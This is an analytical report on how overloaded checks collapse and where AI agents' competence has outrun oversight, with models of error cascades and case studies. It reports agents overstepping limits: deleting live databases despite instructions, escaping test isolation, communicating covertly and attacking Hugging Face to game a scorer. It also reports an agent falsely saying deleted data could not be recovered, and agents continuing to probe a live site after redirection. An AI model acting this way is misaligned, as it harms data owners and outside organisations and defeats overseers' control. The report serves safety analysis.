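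Rudolph and Repenning assume that moderate stress makes people faster and heavy stress makes them worse. This is the Yerkes–Dodson law, which goes back to a 1908 experiment with mice given electric shocks in a maze. Critics doubt that the result holds far beyond the original experiments and consider "stress" too vague a term. Rudolph and Repenning reply that most studies contradicting the law concern strain lasting weeks or months. They say that studies of people under severe time pressure tend to support it, as do many experiments in which correct answers rise and then fall as information arrives faster.

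When the backlog of interruptions is small, a few more make people work faster, and the backlog shrinks again. Once it is large, extra interruptions slow people down, so the backlog grows and slows them further.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the hosting company's engineers have S problems pending and resolve them at this hourly rate:

R = 40 × (S/100) × (1 − S/100)

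With 20 problems pending, they resolve 6.4 an hour. Their output peaks at 10 an hour with 50 pending, then falls to zero with 100 pending.

If 7.5 problems arrive every hour, the pile holds steady when the engineers also resolve 7.5 an hour, which happens at 25 pending problems and again at 75. At 30 or 70 pending, they resolve 8.4 an hour, so the pile shrinks back to 25. At 80, they resolve only 6.4 an hour, so the pile keeps growing. The stable level is therefore 25, and the tipping point is 75.

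When more problems arrive, the two levels move towards each other:

| Arrivals per hour | Stable level | Tipping point | Margin between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 15 | 85 | 70 |
| 7.5 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 8.4 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 9.6 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A 28% rise in arrivals, from 7.5 to 9.6 an hour, cuts the margin from 50 to 20, and a further 4% rise, to 10 an hour, removes it. For this curve the margin is 100 × √(1 − A/10), where A is arrivals per hour, so it shrinks slowly at first and then very fast.

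Suppose a bad morning adds 30 problems at once. At 7.5 arrivals an hour, the pile jumps from 25 to 55 and the engineers recover. At 9.6 arrivals an hour, it jumps from 40 to 70, which is past the tipping point, and they never recover unless someone steps in. Yet on an ordinary day the busier team looks better because it resolves 28% more problems.

The collapse can also start slowly. If a surge leaves 76 problems pending and new ones arrive at 7.5 an hour, the backlog takes nearly eight hours to reach 80 and another six and a half to reach 100.

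### What the simulations showed

Rudolph and Repenning found the same pattern with their own curve. The simulated organisation recovered when they raised the arrival rate by 100% for one minute, but an increase of 120% for the same time made it collapse. In this model a system's vulnerability changes with its workload, sometimes within minutes, whereas normal accident theory treats it as a fixed feature of the system.

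The modellers then let the arrival rate vary at random around a constant average. With small variations, the organisation coped. With variations twice as large, it ran normally for more than fifty minutes, then crossed the tipping point and collapsed within a few more minutes. They then ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variability. At the lowest level, the time to collapse ranged from 78 minutes to 15,000 minutes (more than ten days). Although the modellers knew every number in the system, including the tipping point, they could not have predicted when a given run would collapse.

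They did find a possible warning sign. Before a collapse, the pile grows while people resolve more problems, and then it keeps growing while they resolve fewer. In the worked example, this second stage starts at 50 pending problems. The tipping point is 25 problems beyond that when 7.5 arrive an hour, but only 10 beyond it when 9.6 arrive. The warning therefore gets shorter as the load rises.

Rudolph and Repenning disagree with part of the high-reliability school's advice, which encourages people to stop and question their assumptions. That helps when a problem is unfamiliar, but in an overload people resolve less while they stop to think, and this can push the pile past the tipping point. Rudolph and Repenning prefer rules made in advance, such as the hour at which a climbing team on Everest must turn back wherever it is. They also suggest shedding work. One night, for example, an overloaded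 American aircraft carrier sent a faulty plane to an airfield on land. The plane ran out of fuel, the crew ejected and the navy lost at least $38 million, but Rudolph and Repenning think the decision may have prevented something worse.

### Does the model fit real data?

Rudolph and Repenning presented their model as a theory and did not fit it to measurements from any organisation. They said that the warning sign would be useful only "if this pattern withstands empirical scrutiny".

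Hospital emergency departments seem a good place to look for a tipping point, because staff there work under time pressure and many studies have counted their interruptions. Morrison and Rudolph (2011) used the same model in *Learning from Accident and Error* to argue that a build-up of interruptions could turn a department that corrects itself into a fragile one. They cite studies in which emergency physicians were interrupted about ten times an hour, and nurses more often. But their argument rests on simulation, and they wrote that the role of interruptions in such crises "has not been explored". Morrison and Wears built another simplified model, of patients moving through a department, in *Emergency Department Crowding*. In their simulations, a department became more resilient when it had fewer limits on beds or its staff could cope with more.

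Some parts of the theory have support. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a systematic review, covers studies that link interruptions to a heavier mental workload, poorer awareness of the situation and delayed tasks. One of them linked interruptions to more errors. The studies did not consistently measure or directly test the mental processes behind these effects, and they do not show a department passing a point beyond which it could not recover.

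Even the level of crowding is hard to measure. Hospitals track it with figures such as bed occupancy, waiting-room numbers or length of stay. According to *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding*, another systematic review, none of these captures the whole problem, and differences between them make hospitals hard to compare. A tipping point calculated with one hospital's measure might mean little at another.

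### When AI errors cause more errors

In Rudolph and Repenning's model, problems come from outside. AI agents may make their own. An agent that misreads a failing test edits the wrong file, and the misleading result of that edit spoils its next diagnosis. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model a project that passes back and forth between an AI agent working alone and a person working with AI help. They use a Hawkes process, a type of equation that also describes how earthquakes set off aftershocks:

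rate of errors now = baseline rate + what past errors still add

Each error raises the rate of further errors, and this effect fades with time. The model includes two kinds of error, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and each can lead to more of either. When the person checks the work, the part of the error rate that comes from earlier errors shrinks, but the baseline rate stays the same.

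The tipping point of a process like this is n = 1, where n is the average number of further errors that each error directly causes. If n is below 1, each chain of errors dies out after 1/(1 − n) errors on average, counting the first, which is 2 errors at n = 0.5 and 10 at n = 0.9. At n = 1 the average has no limit. Yan and colleagues do not calculate this point, because their simulated projects end after a fixed time, but the settings for their main simulation give n = 0.5 if nobody checks. If n were 1.25 without checking, checking would have to prevent more than a fifth of the follow-on errors to bring n below 1.

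Their rule for taking back control compares two forecasts. One is the value of the rest of the project if the person takes over now, and the other is its value if the AI carries on. Both allow for later handovers and count the benefits of the work minus the costs of running it, checking it, handing it over and suffering erratic results. The person should start to take over when the first forecast exceeds the second by more than the cost of a handover. The larger the excess, the more urgent the takeover:

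takeover rate = (value with the person − value with the AI − handover cost) ÷ 0.3

The takeover rate stays between 0 and 4, the handover cost is 0.2, and the project lasts 8 units of time. If the person's advantage is 0.5, the rate is 1 and the person takes over after one unit of time on average. At an advantage of 1.4 or more, the average wait is a quarter of a unit, and below 0.2 the AI keeps control. A similar rule governs handing the work back. When the two forecasts are close, whoever has control keeps it, which prevents constant switching.

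This rule is for everyday supervision, and Yan and colleagues say critical incidents may need an immediate override. Calculating the two forecasts also requires knowing every number in the model, which no supervisor would. They therefore trained a program on simulated projects to decide who should be in charge from the record of past errors. When the AI started in charge, the program scored −93.6 on their combined measure of benefits and costs, against −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When the person started in charge, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for keeping the person there.

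### The numbers behind the takeover rule

The scores come from a simulated world whose main numbers Yan and colleagues chose:

| Quantity | Value in the main simulation | What it would take to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Further errors caused by each error (n) | 0.5 | Planting errors in copies of a project and counting what follows |
| Effect of checking | Full effort prevents all follow-on errors | Comparing similar projects with more and less checking |
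| Fixed running cost per unit of time | 3.25 for the person, 1.5 for the AI | A company's accounts |
| Cost of a handover | 0.2 | Timing how long people take to understand work that the AI has left unfinished |
| Penalty for erratic results | 50 | A decision about how much risk to accept |

The answer depends heavily on these choices. When the project began under the AI, the trained program gave the person control 46% of the time. When Yan and colleagues halved the effect of past errors on new ones, the person's share fell to 1%, and when they raised that effect by half, the share rose to 74%. The cost of the person mattered as much. As it rose from 75% to 125% of its original value, the person's share fell from 76% to 14%, and errors per project rose from 5.1 to 6.2. The rule finds the best trade-off between errors and cost, and it accepts more errors when people are expensive, so it does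 not mark a safety limit.

Yan and colleagues looked for evidence that errors cluster in real work. They examined 163 sessions in which AI agents wrote code for five software projects, and found 161 errors. They fitted their model on 85 sessions and tested it on the other 78. The model predicted new errors better when it used the history of earlier ones, and they found a similar gain in 950 runs of a benchmark. But only eight of the 78 test sessions contained more than one error, and the gain on a smaller test set they had used earlier could have been due to chance. They call the analysis exploratory. Errors would also cluster if some tasks were harder than others, in which case catching one error early would not prevent the next.

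Other experiments they cite gave conflicting results on how errors spread. In one, planting wrong steps in a language model's working text made its later answers worse regardless of the model's size, except in versions that reason before answering. In another, false claims faded as they passed through a chain of AI agents. If these results hold, n depends on the kind of model and could change with the next release.

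Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to catastrophes. The first is that the supervisor sees every error as soon as it happens, whereas the dangerous errors are those that pass every check. The second is that an error's severity does not depend on how many errors came before it. A cluster of errors makes the project's results more erratic, which the model penalises, but it does not make each error more severe. The model also leaves out catastrophes caused by one action, such as the destruction of a company's records.

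### Finding a real tipping point

In Rudolph and Repenning's model, people perform worse under pressure but their problems do not multiply, whereas Yan and colleagues' model has errors that multiply but a checker who never tires. Real reviewers of AI work could face multiplying errors while their own performance declines.

In the worked example, 7.5 problems arrive every hour. If each pending problem also causes a new one every 20 hours on average, the stable level rises from 25 to 37.5 and the tipping point falls from 75 to 50, which cuts the margin between them from 50 to 12.5. If each pending problem caused a new one every 18 hours, there would be no stable level, and the pile would grow without end.

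To tell a safe system from one that will become overloaded in this example, the company would have to know the rate of follow-on problems to within about 10%. That would take roughly 400 observed cases, more than twice as many errors as Yan and colleagues found in their 163 sessions. An accurate estimate of the engineers' capacity matters as much. At 9.6 arrivals an hour, overestimating capacity by 5% would hide the fact that the engineers have no margin left, while at 7.5 arrivals an hour the same mistake would barely change the result. The calculation is therefore reliable only when the system is far from its tipping point.

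A bigger difficulty is that the tipping point depends on how people perform when overloaded, and a company that is running well has no data on that. Its engineers have between 20 and 40 problems pending on ordinary days, so their records don't show how fast they would work with 70. If they kept resolving 10 an hour however long the list grew, they would recover from any surge and there would be no tipping point. With 7.5 problems arriving an hour, there would also be no tipping point if their output fell to 8 an hour and stayed there. Records from ordinary days would look the same in both cases as they would if output fell below 7.5 and created a tipping point. The company could learn more by giving engineers test batches of different sizes, though people may behave differently in a test than in a real emergency.

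A tipping point measured for one model may also be wrong for its successor, because the new model may produce work that takes longer to understand, or it may help the engineers with their reviews.

So the models are better at predicting how a system collapses than where its tipping point is. If output falls far enough under pressure, more arrivals will always shrink the margin, a brief surge can do lasting damage, and output can look healthy until shortly before the collapse. A company can act on this without knowing the tipping point, for example by stopping its AI system from submitting new changes whenever the pile rises well above its usual level.

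Such a limit works only if problems stay in the pile until somebody deals with them properly, which Rudolph and Repenning assume. A pilot can't make a garbled message go away by ignoring it, but an engineer can clear a change from the pile by approving it unread. The pile then stays short and the rate of approvals looks excellent, while the checks miss a larger share of errors.

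## Where has a system's competence outrun its checks in practice?

A check can fail even when people carry it out exactly as planned, if the system has changed since the check was designed. This is different from an engineer approving changes without reading them, and it has happened with an airliner, a driver-assistance system and several AI agents. The important questions in each case are what the system could do, what its checks assumed, what had changed, and whether anyone could have seen the mismatch before it did harm.

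### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, set further forward, and these tended to lift the nose when the plane flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To make the plane handle like the older ones, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

The first version of Boeing's MCAS software could move the plane's tail 0.6 degrees in 10 seconds. The released version could move it 2.5 degrees, according to AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*, a news report that relayed the findings of the *New York Times*. In the same redesign, Boeing made MCAS rely on a single sensor of the plane's angle to the air. Boeing's own hazard assessment, reproduced in *From Boeing presentation to Congressional Hearing page 16 of 45*, gives the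 same limit of 2.5 degrees. It rated an unintended activation as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in a wider range of conditions, both below the most serious rating, "catastrophic".

These ratings depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. HeraldNet, a Washington State newspaper site, reported that in the simulator tests behind the ratings, pilots moved the tail once, as MCAS would have done, and recovered by pulling back on the control column. The tests did not simulate a failed sensor or the burst of cockpit warnings it would set off. The 2.5-degree limit also applied to each activation separately, so MCAS could reset and act again until the tail reached its full nose-down position.

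On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in a similar way and killed 157.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, is the fullest official account of what Boeing knew before the two crashes. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react in a simulator to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing later recorded this beside a typical reaction time of about 4 seconds, but never told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In December 2015 a Boeing employee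 who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016 an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The pilots in both crashes fought MCAS in this way.

At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, two heads of the MAX programme approved the redesign, which also let MCAS act at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

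Other investigators found the same weakness in the checks. In September 2019 the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, issued seven recommendations on how manufacturers assess hazards. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately allowed for how several simultaneous alerts would affect the crew (*NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents*). An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and so could not assess Boeing's work independently, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. When the FAA reviewed the redesigned plane, it treated three faults as separate safety issues: MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated activation and how much control it had over the tail (FAA, 2022). The new version of MCAS compares two sensors.

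Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the regulations. The committee replied that if two planes of a compliant design could crash within five months, the regulations were flawed.

MCAS, which was not AI, gained authority without becoming more capable in any ordinary sense. It could move the tail further and act in more situations, but it was no better at judging when the plane needed correction. The checks were still based on a single activation and an alert, undistracted crew. The case is therefore strong evidence that a rise in authority can be catastrophic by itself, but weak evidence about capability.

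### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane. The driver must watch the road throughout and is the main check on its errors.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, investigated Autopilot for almost three years. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2024), found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was not in use, another driver was at fault or the crash was unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the car hit something in front of it that an attentive driver had time to react to. In 111, the driver accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering and the car left the road, and in 145 the car left the road on a slippery surface.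 Investigators identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, and for at least 10 seconds in 19. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could tell what the driver had done, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Yet the drivers had passed Tesla's own test of whether they were paying attention.

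That 82% describes how the crashes happened, not how often drivers fail as a check. If drivers notice 999 hazards out of 1,000 and brake in time, only the one they missed enters the crash files. To calculate how often drivers miss a hazard, NHTSA would also have needed a count of the hazards that drivers avoided.

No one knows Autopilot's crash rate. Tesla's cars mostly send crash data only when an airbag or similar device goes off, which happens in about 18% of the crashes that American police record. If Autopilot crashes were typical, Tesla would have no such data for about four in five of them. NHTSA therefore relied on how the crashes happened and on a comparison with other manufacturers, and did not conclude that cars using Autopilot crashed more often than cars without it.

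NHTSA judged Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined an unusually permissive system with weak checks on the driver. When drivers of Tesla's cars tried to adjust the steering, they felt resistance and the automatic steering switched off, while rival systems let drivers steer and then resumed. Rivals also gave their systems names such as "assist", which suggest that the driver is still in charge. This comparison is the best evidence that the gap between the system's competence and its checks was visible in advance, because an engineer could have made it before anyone crashed.

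In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its American cars with Autopilot, about two million, to strengthen the warnings to drivers. NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 and opened another into whether the recall had worked.

The regulator has since turned to Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which follows routes, changes lanes and obeys traffic lights but still requires the driver to supervise it. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars with this system after 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), reprinted from the Xinhua news agency. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. In March 2026 the regulator moved a separate inquiry into poor visibility, covering 3.2 million cars, to the stage before a decision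 on a recall. That inquiry had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha. Soha also reports that a member of Congress has pressed for action over videos that appear to show drivers asleep at the wheel.

The system took on more of the driving while the main check on it was still a person, whose attention tends to fade as a system improves. But the investigations are still open, and the counts cover very different numbers of cars over different years, so they do not show whether the more capable system is more or less dangerous per mile.

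### Agents that deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin was able to restore it.

Earlier coding assistants suggested code, and a person decided whether to run it. Replit's agent could run commands itself on the application's live database. The check was still a plain-language instruction, which works only if the agent follows it. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistake during development could not reach real data. The company could have seen the need for this without measuring the agent's ability, since software firms had kept the two apart for decades to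 protect live data from human programmers.

Similar accidents have continued. In April 2026 an agent hit an obstacle in its task and deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* mentions that case and describes a later one, in which a law professor asked an agent to correct page numbers while he was at lunch. The agent deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, both of which he recovered from an online backup. In October 2026 an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says months of work were lost.

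The professor and the television company suffered nearly the same error, but the harm depended on whether a usable copy existed. In the formula for catastrophic errors, the two cases differ in the fourth factor, the chance that a missed error is catastrophic. An owner can measure part of that factor by trying to restore a backup before giving an agent access to the original.

### The Hugging Face incident

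In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Some found ways to communicate with each other and get online, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

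Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The agents mostly aimed to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass without a proper solution.

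OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes it fairly clear that the checks rested on several assumptions. One was that the isolation would hold. Another was that an evaluation needed fewer safeguards than a public product because it was meant to measure the models' full ability, so OpenAI left out the instructions, classifiers and monitoring that it uses for customers. The designers had also not planned for agents that would neither succeed nor give up. Of the 898 tasks in this evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

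The scoring did nothing to discourage cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors noted that an agent unable to answer got the same failing mark whether it said so or was caught cheating. The Romanian business site Financiarul describes their analysis in *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, its summary of a *Fortune* article.

The change was partly in the models. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. During that run, agents increasingly probed the limits of their surroundings and communicated without permission. OpenAI says that training had reinforced the probing.

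People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble more than once. The dates come from the company's summary and from the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it:

| Date in 2026 | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team observed an agent communicating and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
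| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in a security evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity brought down an internal service, and staff found that they had gained high-level access to it | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
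| 19–20 July | An alert led staff to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. It closely resembles what Barry Turner found in public inquiries, where several people held parts of the information and nobody put them together. When OpenAI rebuilt the service a few days after the outage, it also cleared the messages the agents had left for one another, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate.

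After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised its surroundings during this kind of evaluation. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The model's ability was the same in both conditions, so a danger point defined only in terms of the model would miss this difference. OpenAI also ran its current monitoring system on the records of the incident and estimated that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had tuned the monitor in its review to the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred.

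The incident is a borderline case of error. OpenAI calls the agents' conduct misaligned, and Wijk and colleagues found passages of written reasoning in which the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. This differs from deleting a file by mistake, so the incident is weak evidence of how often honest errors get past checks. It does show how long an organisation can keep trusting a barrier that no longer works.

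Early reports gave a milder picture. In late July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as completing a task without knowing that they were hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The investigators' findings a month later contradicted this in part. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They looked mainly at 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI had responded to earlier signs, so the evidence about missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

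### Later incidents with agents

As of September 2026, OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face breach the most severe activity of its kind by its models, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. In a similar case, an agent that Anthropic was testing published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real computer systems in about an hour before the package site removed it, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

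In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents a deliberately impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, an organisation that runs a mathematics benchmark, and continued after the researchers tried to move the experiment to a copy of the site. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* relays the account and notes that Epoch AI could not confirm which model was involved.

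Impossible tasks played a part in both the Trajectory Labs experiment and the Hugging Face breach. This suggests that developers should watch for cases where a capable agent has a task it cannot complete, access to the outside world and no acceptable way to stop. Such an agent may do things it would not do on a task it can solve, and a test made up only of solvable tasks would not reveal this.

### How much the cases prove

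None of the incidents with AI agents was catastrophic, even by the standard aviation engineers use. Lemkin and the professor recovered their data. The television company's loss may have been permanent, but nobody was hurt. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, though its agents did reach private data and credentials at Hugging Face. Only the 737 MAX accidents meet the aviation standard, and a fixed rule, not a learning system, caused them. The agent cases show that a system's competence can outrun its checks, but not how likely that is to end in catastrophe.

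Like the disasters that Turner and Vaughan studied, all of these cases are on record because something went wrong. Nobody has counted the times when manufacturers gave software more authority and no harm followed, so we can't say what share of these changes lead to accidents. The cases support only the weaker conclusion that a change in authority or capability is a good time to look for assumptions that no longer hold.

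Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The engineer who raised repeated activation in June 2016 was asking one question among many in a very large programme. The alert of 27 June 2026 was one of an unknown number that OpenAI's staff handled that month. Suppose staff receive 100 such alerts a year and one of them comes before a breach. Stopping the run every time would be unnecessary 99 times, but it would still be the right policy if a breach does more harm than stopping 100 runs. Whether the staff made a poor decision on 27 June depends on how those harms compare and how alarming the alert looked then, so the later breach alone doesn't show that they did.

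Some warnings don't depend on hindsight. The Boeing employee needed only a drawing of the system to ask about the single sensor. Someone with a similar drawing could have asked whether an agent could delete live data, or what it would do when it could not finish its task. People could have found most of these gaps by writing down the assumption behind each check and asking whether it still held after the latest change, but this would not have shown how large the gaps were.

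### What near misses can add

The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft and encountered the same fault. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the tail's motor and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's maintenance log entry did not mention cutting the power. The engineers who worked on the aircraft that night therefore did not know how serious the fault was, and the next crew took off without hearing about it.

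Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for pilots, controllers and mechanics to report safety problems, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report through it. The system is good at finding hazards nobody had thought of, but it can't show how often they occur, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows what share of events people report.

The nuclear industry goes further and attaches a probability to each event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. When a safety pump fails or a plant loses power, its analysts calculate the chance that the event would have led to damage to the reactor core, given everything else that could have failed at the same time. If the chance is at least one in a million, they record the event as a precursor.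 Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how often to expect real damage:

expected catastrophes per year = the sum, over a year's near misses, of the chance that each would have become a catastrophe

The hosting company could do the same. Suppose its engineers search a year's records and find 12 occasions when an AI system's change damaged customer data and only the backup prevented permanent loss. They then try to restore 200 backups, and 3 fail, a rate of 1.5%. The expected rate is 12 × 0.015 = 0.18 catastrophes a year, or about one every five and a half years. If the company will accept only one in ten years, it is already past its danger point, and it can learn this from one year of near misses without ever having had a catastrophe.

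The estimate could be wrong because its inputs are uncertain. The engineers may not find every near miss. With 3 failures in 200 attempts, the true failure rate could easily be half or twice the measured 1.5%. The backup may also fail more often when it is needed, for example if the AI system's change damages the backup too.

For AI agents, it is often unclear what the last defence was. Wijk and colleagues found that activity in the Hugging Face attack dropped on 12 July largely because many of the agents' runs had ended, and because the attack had not turned up much that helped them trick the scorer. Neither was a check designed to stop an attack, and nobody can estimate a failure rate for either. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot", but nobody can yet turn such an incident into a probability.

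### Records of AI incidents

Companies rarely publish the details needed to calculate how harm varies with capability. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, has compiled 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of the cases came with a full explanation of the cause, and only 12%, about seven cases, included the exact model and version. Seven cases are far too few for this calculation.

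The totals also depend on who is counting. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. The *Fortune* article that Financiarul summarises counts more than 100 cases in which agents from leading developers escaped their test environments and attacked outside organisations. Both security companies sell products against such incidents, which gives them a reason to count generously. None of the three sources gives the number of tasks agents carried out in the same period. A rising count could therefore mean that agents are becoming more dangerous, that people are using them more, or only that more companies are reporting incidents.

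After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. They would also ask whether the agent would have gone further under different circumstances. Nuclear analysts ask the equivalent question about a failed pump, and answering it for an AI agent would mean running the same model again under altered conditions. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

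## Do AI errors change gradually or suddenly as capability rises?

In experiments, researchers can give weak and strong models the same tasks, repeat each task many times and compare the failures, which they can't do with incident records. Averages across many tasks have changed slowly in these experiments, while behaviour on particular tasks has sometimes changed abruptly.

### Reliability has improved slowly

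Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the requests, made software tools fail or changed the format of the data.

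They calculated twelve metrics from these runs. One of them measures whether an agent gets the same result each time:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of an agent's five attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in three of five attempts has p = 0.6 and scores 0.2² = 0.04 on that task. With four successes it scores 0.36, and with five it scores 1. An agent with no successes also scores 1, because always failing is perfectly consistent.

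Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time can therefore get very different scores. If the first always succeeds on the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40, it scores 1. If the second has a 60% chance on every task, it scores about 0.23 (rather than 0.04, because with only five attempts per task, some results are lopsided by chance). The hosting company could give an engineer the 40 tasks the first agent fails, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

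Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task, so its results vary more from run to run. The agents also rated their own confidence after each task. Newer models' ratings were closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at giving low ratings to the tasks they had failed, and some recent models were worse.

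In the airline tasks, where the newest models broke fewer rules, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. To combine how often an agent breaks rules with how much harm results, Rabanser and colleagues use this formula:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity runs from 0.25 for minor harm to 1 for the worst. An agent that commits minor violations in 8% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.98, and so does one that commits the worst kind in 2% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters, but the safety score is also an average and can hide them too. The safety score also depends on another language model's judgement.

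They report no sudden break in any of these trends, though 15 models spread over two years would reveal only a large one.

### Errors become less systematic on hard tasks

A falling error rate leaves open what kind of errors remain. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, so a model with high bias makes the same mistake every time. Variance is the scatter around that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

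error-incoherence = variance ÷ total error

The measure is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes, and 1 if its average answer is right and every mistake is a random departure from that answer.

For example, suppose an agent writes code that passes a certain test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The average result is p, so bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, the failure rate, so the incoherence, which is the variance's share of that sum, is p. An agent that always fails the same ten of 100 tests therefore has an incoherence of 0, while an agent that fails each test one time in ten has an incoherence of 0.9, even though both fail 10% of the time.

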